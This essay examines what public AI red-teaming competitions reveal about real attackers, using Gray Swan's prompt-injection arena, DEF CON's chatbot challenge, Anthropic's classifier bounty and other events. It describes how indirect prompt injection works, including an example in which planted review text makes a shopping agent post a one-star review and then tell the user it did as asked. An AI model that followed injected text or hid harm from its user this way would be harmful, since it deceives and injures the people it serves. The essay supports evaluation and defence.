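# What time-boxed AI hacking competitions can and cannot show about real attackers

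## How a public AI hacking competition works, with one result to examine

In a public AI hacking competition, an organiser invites outsiders to attack AI systems for prize money under rules it sets. This is a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. A time-boxed competition has a fixed start and end, a published list of targets, and prizes for meeting stated goals. Many run on an arena, an online platform that hosts attack challenges as single events, in repeated rounds or permanently.

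Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs one such platform, called the Arena. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that the company opened it in September 2024, when most AI applications were still chatbots, and relaunched it in October 2026 with its largest competition to date. Four AI developers (Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI) funded the $300,000 in prizes.

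*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, argues that a fixed list of known attacks is a poor test once developers have trained their models to withstand it. Real attackers study the defence and change their attacks to get round it, which is why the field calls them adaptive attackers. People competing for money will also look for new ways in, so a defence that holds up against them has passed a harder test than a static benchmark. How much harder the test is, and how close it is to a real attack, depends on what the competitors could attack and under which rules.

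### Models, agents and products

The simplest target is a model by itself, a trained system that takes in text, and often images, and writes a reply. The usual attack is a jailbreak, input that makes the model give help its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak is universal when it works across many forbidden requests. Gray Swan's first event, in September and October 2024, was a jailbreaking contest. Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 people competing for $40,000 and about 100,000 attempts on 25 models.

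An agent is an AI model that can act through tools, for instance by sending email, running code or using a browser. The harness is the software that turns a model into a product by giving it tools, permissions and memory. Companies usually add safeguards such as filters on inputs and outputs, prompts that ask the user's permission, monitoring and account bans. The same model can therefore run behind a plain chat window or a coding assistant with access to a company's files. An attack that works on the chat window may not work on the coding assistant, and the damage it could do is different.

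Agents also made a second kind of attack worth an attacker's time. Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material the system reads, such as an email or a web page. Suppose someone asks an agent to sort her inbox, and one message contains an instruction to forward her bank statements. She is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the person typing is the attacker. Gray Swan's Dziemian (2026) stresses in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that the user in this situation has done nothing wrong. She may never find out about the attack, because most people look only at the agent's final answer.

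Some competitions put a defended application in front of the competitors. In the winter of 2024–25, Microsoft used an email assistant that already had protections against prompt injection, as described in *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024). Others put up a commercial product. Cato Networks, which sells a monitoring tool for agents called AgentSense, offered $10,000 to each of the first three people to compromise a workflow protected by the tool. The offer also looked like a way to get early publicity, according to TechRadar's *This security company is offering $10,000*. Other "AI hacking competitions" are games. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a $100,000 challenge that ran from 31 August to 29 September, the security company CrowdStrike built a game to teach defenders what attacks on agents look like. A high score there is evidence about the player, but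 hardly about any AI system on the market.

### From target list to prize money

The rules of a challenge held on Gray Swan's platform from 8 March to 6 April 2025 are a good example of how these competitions work. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* sets out the rules. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, sponsored the $171,800 prize pool with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

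The organiser starts with a list of behaviours, also called scenarios. Each is a forbidden outcome that competitors have to bring about, such as getting an agent to reveal confidential data or carry out a transaction its instructions rule out. In the 2025 event, new behaviours and models arrived in four waves, roughly one a week, so that latecomers could still win prize money. Competitors did not know which company's model they were attacking. Anyone who tried to work it out risked disqualification, presumably because knowing would let them target one company's model or go easy on another's.

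A competitor picks a behaviour and a model, writes an attack, reads the response and tries again. Gray Swan allowed one account per person, required people to write every attack by hand, and told them to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the competition closed. A panel of AI judges ruled on each submission immediately. Competitors who thought the panel was wrong could appeal to a human judge at UK AISI.

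The prize rules influenced how competitors spent their time. About half of the pool, $86,000, went to leaderboards that ranked competitors by number of breaks, with ties settled by speed. A second break of the same behaviour on the same model earned no extra points. Competitors shared another $45,000 in proportion to their number of breaks. These rules encouraged people to collect many easy breaks rather than work on models that were hard to break, although a $300 bonus for the first person to break every behaviour of a wave on a given model partly offset this incentive. Gray Swan also paid $5,000 to first-time breakers and $10,000 for finding agents that refused harmless requests.

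Organisers differ in how strictly they judge submissions. In one of its earlier challenges, Gray Swan required attacks to work in every one of several test cases, and only about 7% of submissions passed. The closing date can also change. Microsoft reserved the right to extend its email contest if too few levels had been solved by at least four teams.

A properly run competition involves no real victims. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the company builds simulated environments, has its own staff and third parties check whether anyone can break out of them, and monitors what the agents do. The company also runs private arenas for AI developers, with vetted participants under nondisclosure agreements and sometimes with models that have had their guardrails removed. The public hears about the public competitions, and the organiser usually decides how much of the attack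 data to release.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In March 2026 Gray Swan published the results of a competition called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. It is a good example because it is large and recent, its organisers described the method in detail, and people quote its numbers.

Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for a prize pool of $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered three settings. In the tool-use setting, the agents included email assistants, shopping bots and smart-home controllers. In the coding setting they worked on software projects, and in the computer-use setting they operated a screen as a person would. The scenarios came in waves. The organisers treated the first wave of four as a pilot and reported results only for the other 37. Three of the models could not process images, so competitors could attack them in only 29 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was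 added late, and its figures come from the last wave alone.

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what he can see and do, and what he wants. In this competition, the attacker could write one passage in something the agent would read, such as a product review, a file in a code project or a note on a web page. He chose a scenario and an anonymised model, and the interface showed him the agent's instructions, the user's request and the slot for his text. He had to get the agent both to carry out a particular harmful action and to keep the user from noticing.

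One of the organisers' examples combines the two goals. A user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review of a product. The assistant first reads the existing reviews, where the competitor has planted text. It then posts a one-star review and tells the user that the five-star review is up.

Two judges checked every submission. A program compared the agent's tool calls, commands or clicks with the target action specified in the scenario. An AI model then scored the agent's last visible turn from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, mostly about concealment and false explanations, without seeing the text the attacker had planted. To succeed, an attack had to satisfy both judges. In another example, a user asks an agent to buy a particular coffee, and planted text on the product page urges it to choose a larger pack. The agent bought what the user had asked for and said nothing suspicious.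 The attempt passed on concealment because there was nothing to conceal, but the program correctly recorded a failed attack. An attack also counted as failed if the agent did the damage and then told the user about it, which matters more for interpreting the numbers.

Competitors made 271,588 attempts. They submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks counted. The organisers counted all attempts, including those nobody submitted, which gives a rate of about 3.2%. Counting only submissions would give a higher rate.

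Attack success rates varied widely between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, and competitors broke it in all 37 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, or about 60 successes, across 13 of the 37 scenarios. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Across all the models, the organisers found only a weak correlation between success rates and scores on a test of graduate-level science questions, and with so few models it was not statistically significant. The company that trained a model was a better predictor of its success rate.

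Success rates also varied by setting, at 4.8% for attacks on tool-use agents, 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. The organisers suspect the coding figure is low because they built those scenarios from transcripts of real coding sessions, which may look more like the material developers use in safety training. If they are right, some of the gap comes from how they built the scenarios, and coding agents are not necessarily safer.

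They also found one family of near-identical attacks that, with small wording changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Only four people wrote all the attacks in that family and the next three most widespread families.

After the event, Gray Swan released the scenarios, the judging system and 95 attacks that had worked on one openly available model but on none of the closed commercial ones. UK AISI and CAISI received the full data. AI developers received the attacks on their own models and on the openly available ones. Gray Swan withheld some attacks for future tests.

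Two of the organisations involved had an interest in the results. Gray Swan sells testing and monitoring for AI agents, and Dziemian ends his summary of the results with an invitation to book a demonstration. Anthropic, whose model did best, had proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design. Meta helped to develop the scenarios, and OpenAI and the two government institutes gave comments. The models were anonymised, which partly addresses the concern about Anthropic, because competitors could not knowingly go easy on any company's model. The organisers also checked whether models with high attack success rates had drawn more attackers, and found no such pattern. The choice of scenarios could still have suited some models better than others, though nothing in the published results suggests that it did.

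### What the organisers warn against

The organisers warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of how secure a model is in real deployment. Most of their reasons concern conditions that made the task easier for the competitors.

The competitors saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. A stranger who plants text on a web page usually doesn't know what the user has asked for or what else the agent has read. The organisers therefore call their threat model more permissive than typical real conditions, and describe the rates as an upper bound on what a single planted text can achieve.

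Gray Swan also asked providers that screen inputs and outputs by default to switch the screening off, because the aim was to measure the models. Fredrikson later told Kahn that everything on the public Arena is a "guardrailed" version of a model, but in this event, at least, competitors faced whatever resistance the developer had trained into the model, not the full set of safeguards that a paying customer might have around it. By default, the organisers ran the models with extended step-by-step reasoning turned off. Many users leave it on, and a small comparison on one model suggested that reasoning helps a little against injection.

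Other limits have the opposite effect. Each attack was a single planted text, so participants could not build up an intrusion over several steps, an approach the organisers acknowledge has had some success elsewhere. They judged each attack once per model, although an attack that worked does not always work again. The fifty most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a model's rate partly reflects which of them spent time on it and what they tried.

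"Upper bound" is a fair description of the conditions, which favoured the attacker in the ways just listed, but it doesn't mean that no attacker could do better than 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. That figure is an average over every attempt, from a beginner's first to the best competitor's best. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers another Gray Swan test of the same model, using attacks described as very strong. These got through 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The two tests used different attacks and counted differently, so one result can't be used to correct the other. But a buyer who had seen only one of them would have a very different idea of the risk depending on which it was.

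Dziemian argues, reasonably, that even a half-percent success rate gives attackers a persistent opening, because agents in use may read thousands of outside texts a day. But the number of successful attacks also depends on how many of those texts contain an attack, which no competition can measure. Half a percent of the attacks that do arrive could still be enough for attackers if the prize is someone's bank account and sending another email is free.

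People have drawn different conclusions from this event. Dziemian wrote that "no model was immune" and that breaks continued at a roughly constant rate to the end. CAISI emphasized the sharp differences between models and thinks such comparisons can help users judge the risks of models they might adopt. Developers also like rankings, and by July 2026 Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, had relayed results from an indirect prompt injection benchmark that rated Claude Opus 5 "the most robust model evaluated". Attackers succeeded against it 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within fifteen.

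Someone could cite the Arena's numbers to claim that every model can be hijacked, that one model is safer than another, or that a model resists 99.5% of attacks. These claims differ greatly in strength, and anyone who has to choose a model, approve a product or write a policy needs to know which of them the result supports.

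## What a successful attack proves and what a failed one does not

The claim that attackers can hijack every model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is the easiest to support, because it needs only one success per model. A working attack proves that a weakness exists. Proving that a model is secure would require showing that every text an attacker could plant would fail, and nobody can try them all. If no one breaks a target, the organiser knows only that these participants did not find a way in under the competition's rules and time limit.

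A successful attack shows only that a system can be broken under the conditions of the event, which in the Arena favoured the attacker. The same attack may also fail when repeated, because language models choose their words partly at random. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran 2,679 of the Arena's successful attacks, and many failed the second time, even on the model they had originally broken. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

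In the reruns, the 44 sampled attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. So an attack that breaks the strongest model should also worry people who use weaker ones, but breaking a weak model is little evidence that the strong ones are vulnerable.

### Schneier's case against cracking contests

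The argument that surviving a contest proves little is older than language models. In December 1998, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier criticized companies that offered a prize to anyone who could break their encryption or firewall and then treated the unclaimed prize as proof of security. He called contests "a terrible way to demonstrate security" and gave three reasons (Schneier, 1998, *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*). Rothke (2000) later reminded a security mailing list that he had made a similar case a month earlier.

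Schneier's first reason was that the rules were unfair. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they take even theoretical weaknesses seriously. Contest organisers often handed out encrypted text without explaining the algorithm, and decided in advance what counted as winning. The designers of the FEAL cipher ran a contest like this in the mid-1980s. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly, using several methods.

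AI competitions are better in one respect, since the Arena's competitors knew more about the conversation than most real attackers would. But they couldn't inspect the model and didn't know its name. The organisers also still decide what counts as a win. In the Arena, they required attackers to hide the damage from the user.

Schneier also complained that nobody could tell how much work had gone into a contest. Ten people spending 100 hours each might have done 1,000 hours of analysis, or they might all have tried the same things, and their skill was unknown. This is now the most outdated part of his argument, because arenas log every attempt and organisers publish much of what they learn from the logs. Dziemian and colleagues reported that most models drew between 130 and 160 different attackers, and they sorted the attempts into 27 strategies with a success rate for each. Readers can also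 see that Opus 4.5's result rests on about 12,000 attempts. Schneier wrote that the true measure of trustworthiness is the amount of analysis, and a published record of effort is at least a rough measure of that.

A count of attempts is only a rough measure of effort, because it doesn't show how good the attempts were. Outsiders also can't check how much of the effort was duplicated, since only UK AISI and CAISI received the full data.

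Schneier's third reason was money. He calculated that at $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize paid for two weeks of a competent cryptanalyst's time, which was not enough to get through the code. At the same rate, the Arena's $40,000 would buy 320 hours, or about 40 minutes for each of the 464 participants. They evidently put in much more than that, since their 271,588 attempts would come to more than 4,500 hours if each took one minute. Schneier approved of the prizes that the company RSA offered for factoring large numbers, because researchers already wanted to factor them and the contest just drew attention to the problem. Researchers probably already want to work on prompt injection too, so the size of the prize matters less than he feared.

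That month, someone on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1998) replied with a fourth reason, that people who find a way in may not report it because they can earn far more by waiting until the product ships and then using what they know. Schneier had allowed for this in his own example, in which he offers $10,000 to the first person who breaks into his house and steals a book. If nobody claims the prize, perhaps no burglar heard about it, or perhaps one got in, looked around, and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to take.

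Arenas offer some protection against this, because they record attempts that competitors never submit for judging. An organiser who checks these records can find good attacks among them, but not those that competitors tried only at home on ordinary accounts.

### The Swiss Post intrusion test of 2019

Schneier's warning came true in Switzerland, in a public test of voting software. Swiss Post, the national postal company, wanted to offer the cantons a new e-voting system built on software from Scytl. The law required it to publish the source code, which it did on 7 February 2019. The federal government and the cantons had also agreed to let outsiders attack the system, and the test ran from 25 February to 24 March. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) reports that about 3,200 people from 137 countries took part and submitted 173 findings. The authorities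 and Swiss Post confirmed 16 of these, all in the lowest severity category. Nobody got into the system or changed a vote.

On 12 March, about halfway through the test, the Swiss Federal Chancellery announced that researchers had found a significant flaw by studying the code and its documentation. The new system was supposed to provide mathematical proofs that would reveal any tampering with the votes. Before decrypting the votes, several servers shuffle them so that nobody can link a vote to a voter, and each server must prove that it shuffled the votes without replacing any. Lewis, Pereira and Teague showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that an authority who knew certain secret values could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed the check.

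Swiss Post accepted that the flaw could allow undetectable manipulation but played down the danger, saying in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019) that an attacker would have needed control of Swiss Post's secured infrastructure and help from several insiders. It also said that the error had been known since 2017 and that Scytl had failed to correct it fully. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) agreed that the flaw didn't let anyone into the system, but concluded that the system did not meet the legal requirements.

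Swiss Post's defence was accurate, but the proofs were meant to guard against dishonest insiders. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, explains that the Swiss rules required the result to be correct as long as at least one server-side component was honest, even if the others were cheating.

More flaws followed, including one in the check that lets voters confirm that the system has registered their vote correctly. The same flaw was in the older system that four cantons had used since 2016. Swiss Post withdrew its system from the votes of 19 May. By then it had received 84 reports about the source code and classed three as critical. It ruled out any manipulation of earlier votes, and the Chancellery said it had no indication of any.

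The 3,200 participants had little chance of finding these flaws, and ten times as many people would probably have found none either. PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system* quotes SCRT, the security company that oversaw the test, which said participants could not directly access the back-end, so the attack surface for corrupting votes on the server was "very limited".

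Accounts differ on whether the researchers worked outside the test. They used copies of the code circulating online, and so avoided the non-disclosure agreement that Swiss Post attached to its own release. Swiss Post reported the intrusion test and the code review as separate results. The Swiss Federal Chancellery treated the release of the code as part of the test, and in *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting* (2019) it expressed satisfaction that these measures had exposed weaknesses. The Chancellery has a point, because the researchers would have had no code to read without the duty to publish. But the intrusion test, the part of the exercise that resembled a hacking competition, found nothing serious.

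Something similar happened with the next version, which was open to review before its planned launch in 2022. In *A privacy attack on the SwissPost e-voting system*, Cortier, Debant and Gaudry found that dishonest authorities could learn how chosen voters had voted. Swiss Post still holds public intrusion tests. In the 2026 test, participants connected from 5,479 IP addresses and sent in 85 reports. Swiss Post (2026) confirmed six of them and announced that the ballot box remained "untouched". This time it also let 20 selected testers examine the system in greater detail, which addresses at least part of the problem SCRT described.

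The comparison with AI is imperfect because nobody can yet read a model for mistakes the way Lewis and her colleagues read the Swiss code. But anyone with access can read the harness around a model, and a competition that lets people enter text in only one place does not test the rest of the harness.

### How much a run of failures rules out

Even so, a long run of failed attacks can give an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. If p were any higher, n failures in a row would be less than 5% likely.

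If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 100 failures in a row, the success rate is probably below 3%. It takes 3,000 failures to bring the limit down to 0.1% and three million to bring it down to one in a million, and no number of failures brings it to zero.

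Competitors failed to break Opus 4.5 in 24 of the Arena's 37 scored scenarios. If the 12,000 attempts were spread evenly, each scenario received about 324. Zero successes in 324 attempts is consistent with a success rate as high as about 0.9% per attempt (3/324, the approximate 95% upper bound). At that rate, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 further attempts, with about a one in 10,000 chance of failing them all. So a persistent attacker might still break a scenario that nobody broke during the competition.

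The assumption of an even split is probably wrong, since competitors could choose their scenarios and the organisers say effort was uneven. The limit is about 6% if people gave up on a scenario after 50 attempts, and 0.3% if they tried 1,000 times.

The 0.9% is also a worst case for any single scenario, and it cannot be the true rate for all 24. If all 37 scenarios had a success rate of 0.9%, we would expect only about two to remain unbroken. Some of the 24 may be close to impossible to break, but we can't tell which from the data.

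For the scenarios that are breakable, though, the limit is too low, because the attempts weren't independent. A small group of competitors did most of the attacking, and people reuse their own ideas and copy what works. Suppose the 324 attempts on one scenario were ten ideas, each reworded about thirty times. If all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, these count as roughly ten attempts, and the limit rises from 0.9% to about 26%. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but that leaves rewordings in. Their margins of error are probably too narrow for the same reason. Their 95% interval for attacks on tool-use agents, 4.68% to 4.96%, is about what the textbook formula gives for 90,000 independent attempts.

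Dependence between attempts also means that persistent attackers succeed less often than they would if attempts were independent. In Gray Swan's other test of Opus 4.5, which used very strong attacks, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded. With independent attempts, at least one of ten would have succeeded 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred 99% of the time. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Presumably some targets were broken quickly while others withstood any number of attempts. The data therefore can't rule out the near-certain break in 1,000 attempts, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast.

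The other problem is that the calculation treats the attempts as a random sample of the attacks that matter. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that a failure probability only means something relative to a stated distribution of prompts, that is, which prompts turn up and how often. Automated red teaming concentrates on prompts that work, so it is good at finding failures but does not show how common they are.

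To estimate rare failures, one study defines an artificial distribution of prompts by having a separate language model turn random numbers into prompts. It then estimates the chance of a failure in stages. A one-in-1,000 event, for example, can be split into three steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, which are much easier to measure. The study tried this on twelve models with failures such as extremely long replies, which waste computing power. The estimates differed substantially between models, and between prompt distributions for the same model. The paper warns against reading its figures as estimates of how often such failures happen in real use.

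A competition has no stated distribution of attacks. Competitors try what they think is worth trying for a share of the prize money, and criminals would try other things. Many criminals would do worse because they would have less information. Someone with a technique that none of the competitors knew could do much better, and the 3/n limit doesn't apply to techniques that nobody tried.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

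Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of failed attempts. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to use a small test to predict what would happen when a model handled many more requests. They estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it works on any one try, rather than recording only whether it worked. A jailbreak that failed in a test may have an elicitation probability of zero, or it may work once in a thousand tries.

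If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-20,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is above 99%. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data, where the total risk could be high even though no single query worked reliably.

Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a bigger set of queries will contain more extreme ones. To predict how extreme, the researchers converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to estimate rarer, higher scores. For example, they could use the highest-scoring one in 100 and one in 1,000 from a test of 1,000 queries to estimate the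 score of the highest one in 100,000.

Researchers tested a forecasting method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, so the researchers could forecast from a small sample and check the result against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts of the single most effective query were within a factor of ten. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries.

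A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is much better than no estimate. But to save computing time, most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, whereas a real attacker would accept any useful answer. A smaller test came closer to a real attack by sampling many complete replies from one model, and the forecasts held up fairly well.

Gray Swan judged each attack only once per model, so its records can't be used to tell whether a failed attack would work one time in fifty or never. Organisers of AI competitions could rerun a sample of the failed attacks on Opus 4.5's 24 unbroken scenarios a few hundred times each, which would help to separate the scenarios that are nearly broken from those that aren't. This would cost more than the original judging but wouldn't need new competitors.

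The forecasts still depend on strong assumptions. The test queries have to come from the same distribution as the later ones, and there have to be enough of them to show what the extreme cases look like. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the number of queries they had tested. They expect the method to work for billions of queries but haven't shown that it does. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt, though they acknowledge that real ones may change their queries in response to the model. A forecast based on the first week of a competition would not account for new ideas attackers had in the second.

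## How long the target was under attack

Organisers usually give the length of a competition in days or weeks, which is a poor guide to how hard people attacked any one target, because a month of effort could go into one model or be spread over fifty. To judge a result, readers need to know how many hours of skilled work went into each target and whether attackers were still finding new ways in when the event closed.

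### Fifty minutes each at DEF CON

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, attacked chatbots from eight AI companies in the Generative Red Team Challenge. According to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), 2,244 people took turns at 156 laptops over two and a half days. Each had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 tasks as possible, such as getting a model to make an arithmetic mistake or to describe an invented place as real. They held 17,469 conversations with the models, about eight per person.

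If everyone had one session, the event came to about 1,870 hours of attacking, or about 11 hours for each of the 21 tasks on each of the eight models. Effort was uneven across tasks. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,350 conversations on the most popular task, extracting a hidden credit card number. The least popular, showing that a model overcorrects for minority groups, drew 191, or about 24 per model. Even if a model had not failed in any of those 24, its failure rate could have been as high as about 12% under the 3/n rule.

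People still found many flaws in 50 minutes. They submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and the organisers accepted 2,702 (42%). CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes an 11-year-old who got detailed directions to a volcano that doesn't exist. A doctoral student from Germany noticed that the models were more likely to state false information confidently in German than in English. Finding that required knowing German, so more time would not have helped people who spoke only English.

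In the organisers' later report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), Storchan, Kumar and colleagues found that the most successful approaches were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Participants asked for a story or claimed to be an authority on the subject. The report notes that innocent users may do the same by accident and get the answer they want to hear instead of the correct one. Short sessions with a large and varied crowd are well suited to finding failures like these, which ordinary customers will also run into.

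Time-boxed competitions are much less suited to finding weaknesses that take days of work. A security researcher with 20 years of experience in hacking contests told CyberScoop that he normally gets through such events easily but "kind of struggled" with the 2023 chatbot event. He might have done better with a week to learn how the models behaved. The event supports the claim that chatbots at the time failed easily, but a model that held out for 50 minutes at a time had not passed a serious test.

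At the following year's event, 495 hackers all worked on a single model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). The organisers paid those who could show that the model's documentation needed to disclose something about its limits or hazards.

### Anthropic's two-month bounty and seven-day demo

Anthropic tested the same kind of defence twice, for different lengths of time and with different results. The defence consists of classifiers, separate AI models that read what the user types and what the chatbot writes, and block anything that looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, a two-month programme on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak to get the protected model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to answer ten forbidden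 questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top payment was $15,000 per report.

Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave.

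The researchers also estimated the hours of work behind this result, which few organisers do. They divided the usage logs into blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each person was active, and calibrated the totals against participants' self-reported hours from a survey. The average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic advertises "over 3,000 hours", the cautious end of this range, which is sensible because people may overstate their own hours. Active participants averaged about 26 hours each, compared with less than one at DEF CON.

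The bounty was a serious test, but the system was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Such a strict filter is easier to defend, but too strict for a commercial product. One report also seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, after the output filter had flagged the output, and they didn't count it against the classifiers. That was reasonable in a test of classifiers, but a real attacker could have used the error anyway.

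A public demo followed, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes on the company's website. From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a protected Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic had improved the system since the prototype to reduce needless refusals. It counted 339 participants, who held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total. That count apparently leaves out people who didn't pass any question, since 339 is also the number who passed the first one.

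Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, passed them all on the sixth and seventh days. One of the four had a universal jailbreak. Another had a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal, because it needed parts of the answer fed in and had to be changed for some questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

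If the event had closed after five days, nobody would have broken the system in about 2,600 hours of trying, assuming effort was even across the week. Applying the 3/n rule to hours instead of attempts, someone could then have claimed with 95% confidence that a break took at least 880 hours on average. Over the next two days, four participants broke the system in about 1,060 hours, or one for every 265. The claim would still have been too high if half of the 3,700 hours fell in the last two days. It would have been at least 620 hours per break, compared with about 460 in those two days.

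The rule failed because it assumes that the chance of success is the same in every hour. People in the demo learned as they went and had eight levels to clear, so full successes were likely to come late. Prize money may also have contributed. Anthropic announced cash prizes only on 5 February, after the demo had started, offering $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Someone who joined for the money had at most five days, and the first full success came about three days after the announcement.

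All four successes came in the last two days, which suggests that more people would have got through in a second week, perhaps many more, though we don't know how many.

In other ways, the demo made the attackers' job too easy. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker can only find out by following the instructions, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people had a fixed target. On a live service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated the classifiers in response. A real attacker might therefore never get a sixth day under the same conditions, although one who avoided notice could have far more than seven days.

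### Ten days on eleven challenges

In September 2025, HackerOne and the training platform Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with 11 challenges, in which players had to extract protected data from AI systems or manipulate their output. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed the logs. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one challenge.

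The length of a contest is a poor measure of how long players spent working. In the logs, the median time to solve a first challenge was 13.6 hours from the start of the contest, but about 19 minutes from when the player first opened a challenge. The other 13 hours or so were mostly sleep, work and time zones, all of which are included in a headline figure of "ten days".

Of the active players, 98.2% solved the introductory challenge, which is unsurprising because players had to solve at least one challenge to count as active. Only 34.1% solved the last challenge, which required getting around a system's access rules in several steps to read private performance reviews. The lowest solve rate among the other ten challenges was 61%.

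The 34.1% solve rate counts players who never tried the final challenge as failures. Of the 217 active players, 170 opened it and 74 solved it. Among the 124 who had solved at least ten challenges by the end, 73 solved the final one, or 59%. Of the other 93, 46 tried it and one succeeded. The layered defences stopped nearly all of the weaker players, but most of the strong ones got through within ten days, although Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that such defences still frustrate skilled players.

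The organisers built these challenges to be solvable, so the solve rates reflect the players more than any product. But the rates do suggest that a short event is likely to miss attacks that need several steps, because fewer people can carry them out and people generally get to them after the easy ones. If a company tests an agent for a weekend and hears only about simple tricks, the test may have ended before anyone got to the harder attacks.

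Solves came fastest in the first 48 hours and then levelled off. Each player could solve each challenge only once, and 72 players solved all 11, so the total had to level off eventually, whatever the state of the defences. The levelling-off therefore doesn't show that the contest lasted long enough. Interpreting a similar pattern in any contest requires knowing what the organisers counted.

### Whether the breaks were slowing down

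A break curve plots the total number of successful attacks on a target against the number of attempts. If attackers are running out of ideas, successes become rarer and the curve flattens. If the curve is still climbing steadily at the end, the event closed before the attackers ran out of ideas.

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on every model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The totals therefore depended on when the event closed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had about 1,670 successful attacks against it and Claude Opus 4.5 about 60, but if the event had ended after half as many attempts, the numbers would have been around 830 and 30. If it had run twice as long, they would probably have doubled. The headline total of 8,648 successful attacks partly reflects how long the Arena was open, so it isn't comparable with the total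 from a shorter or longer event.

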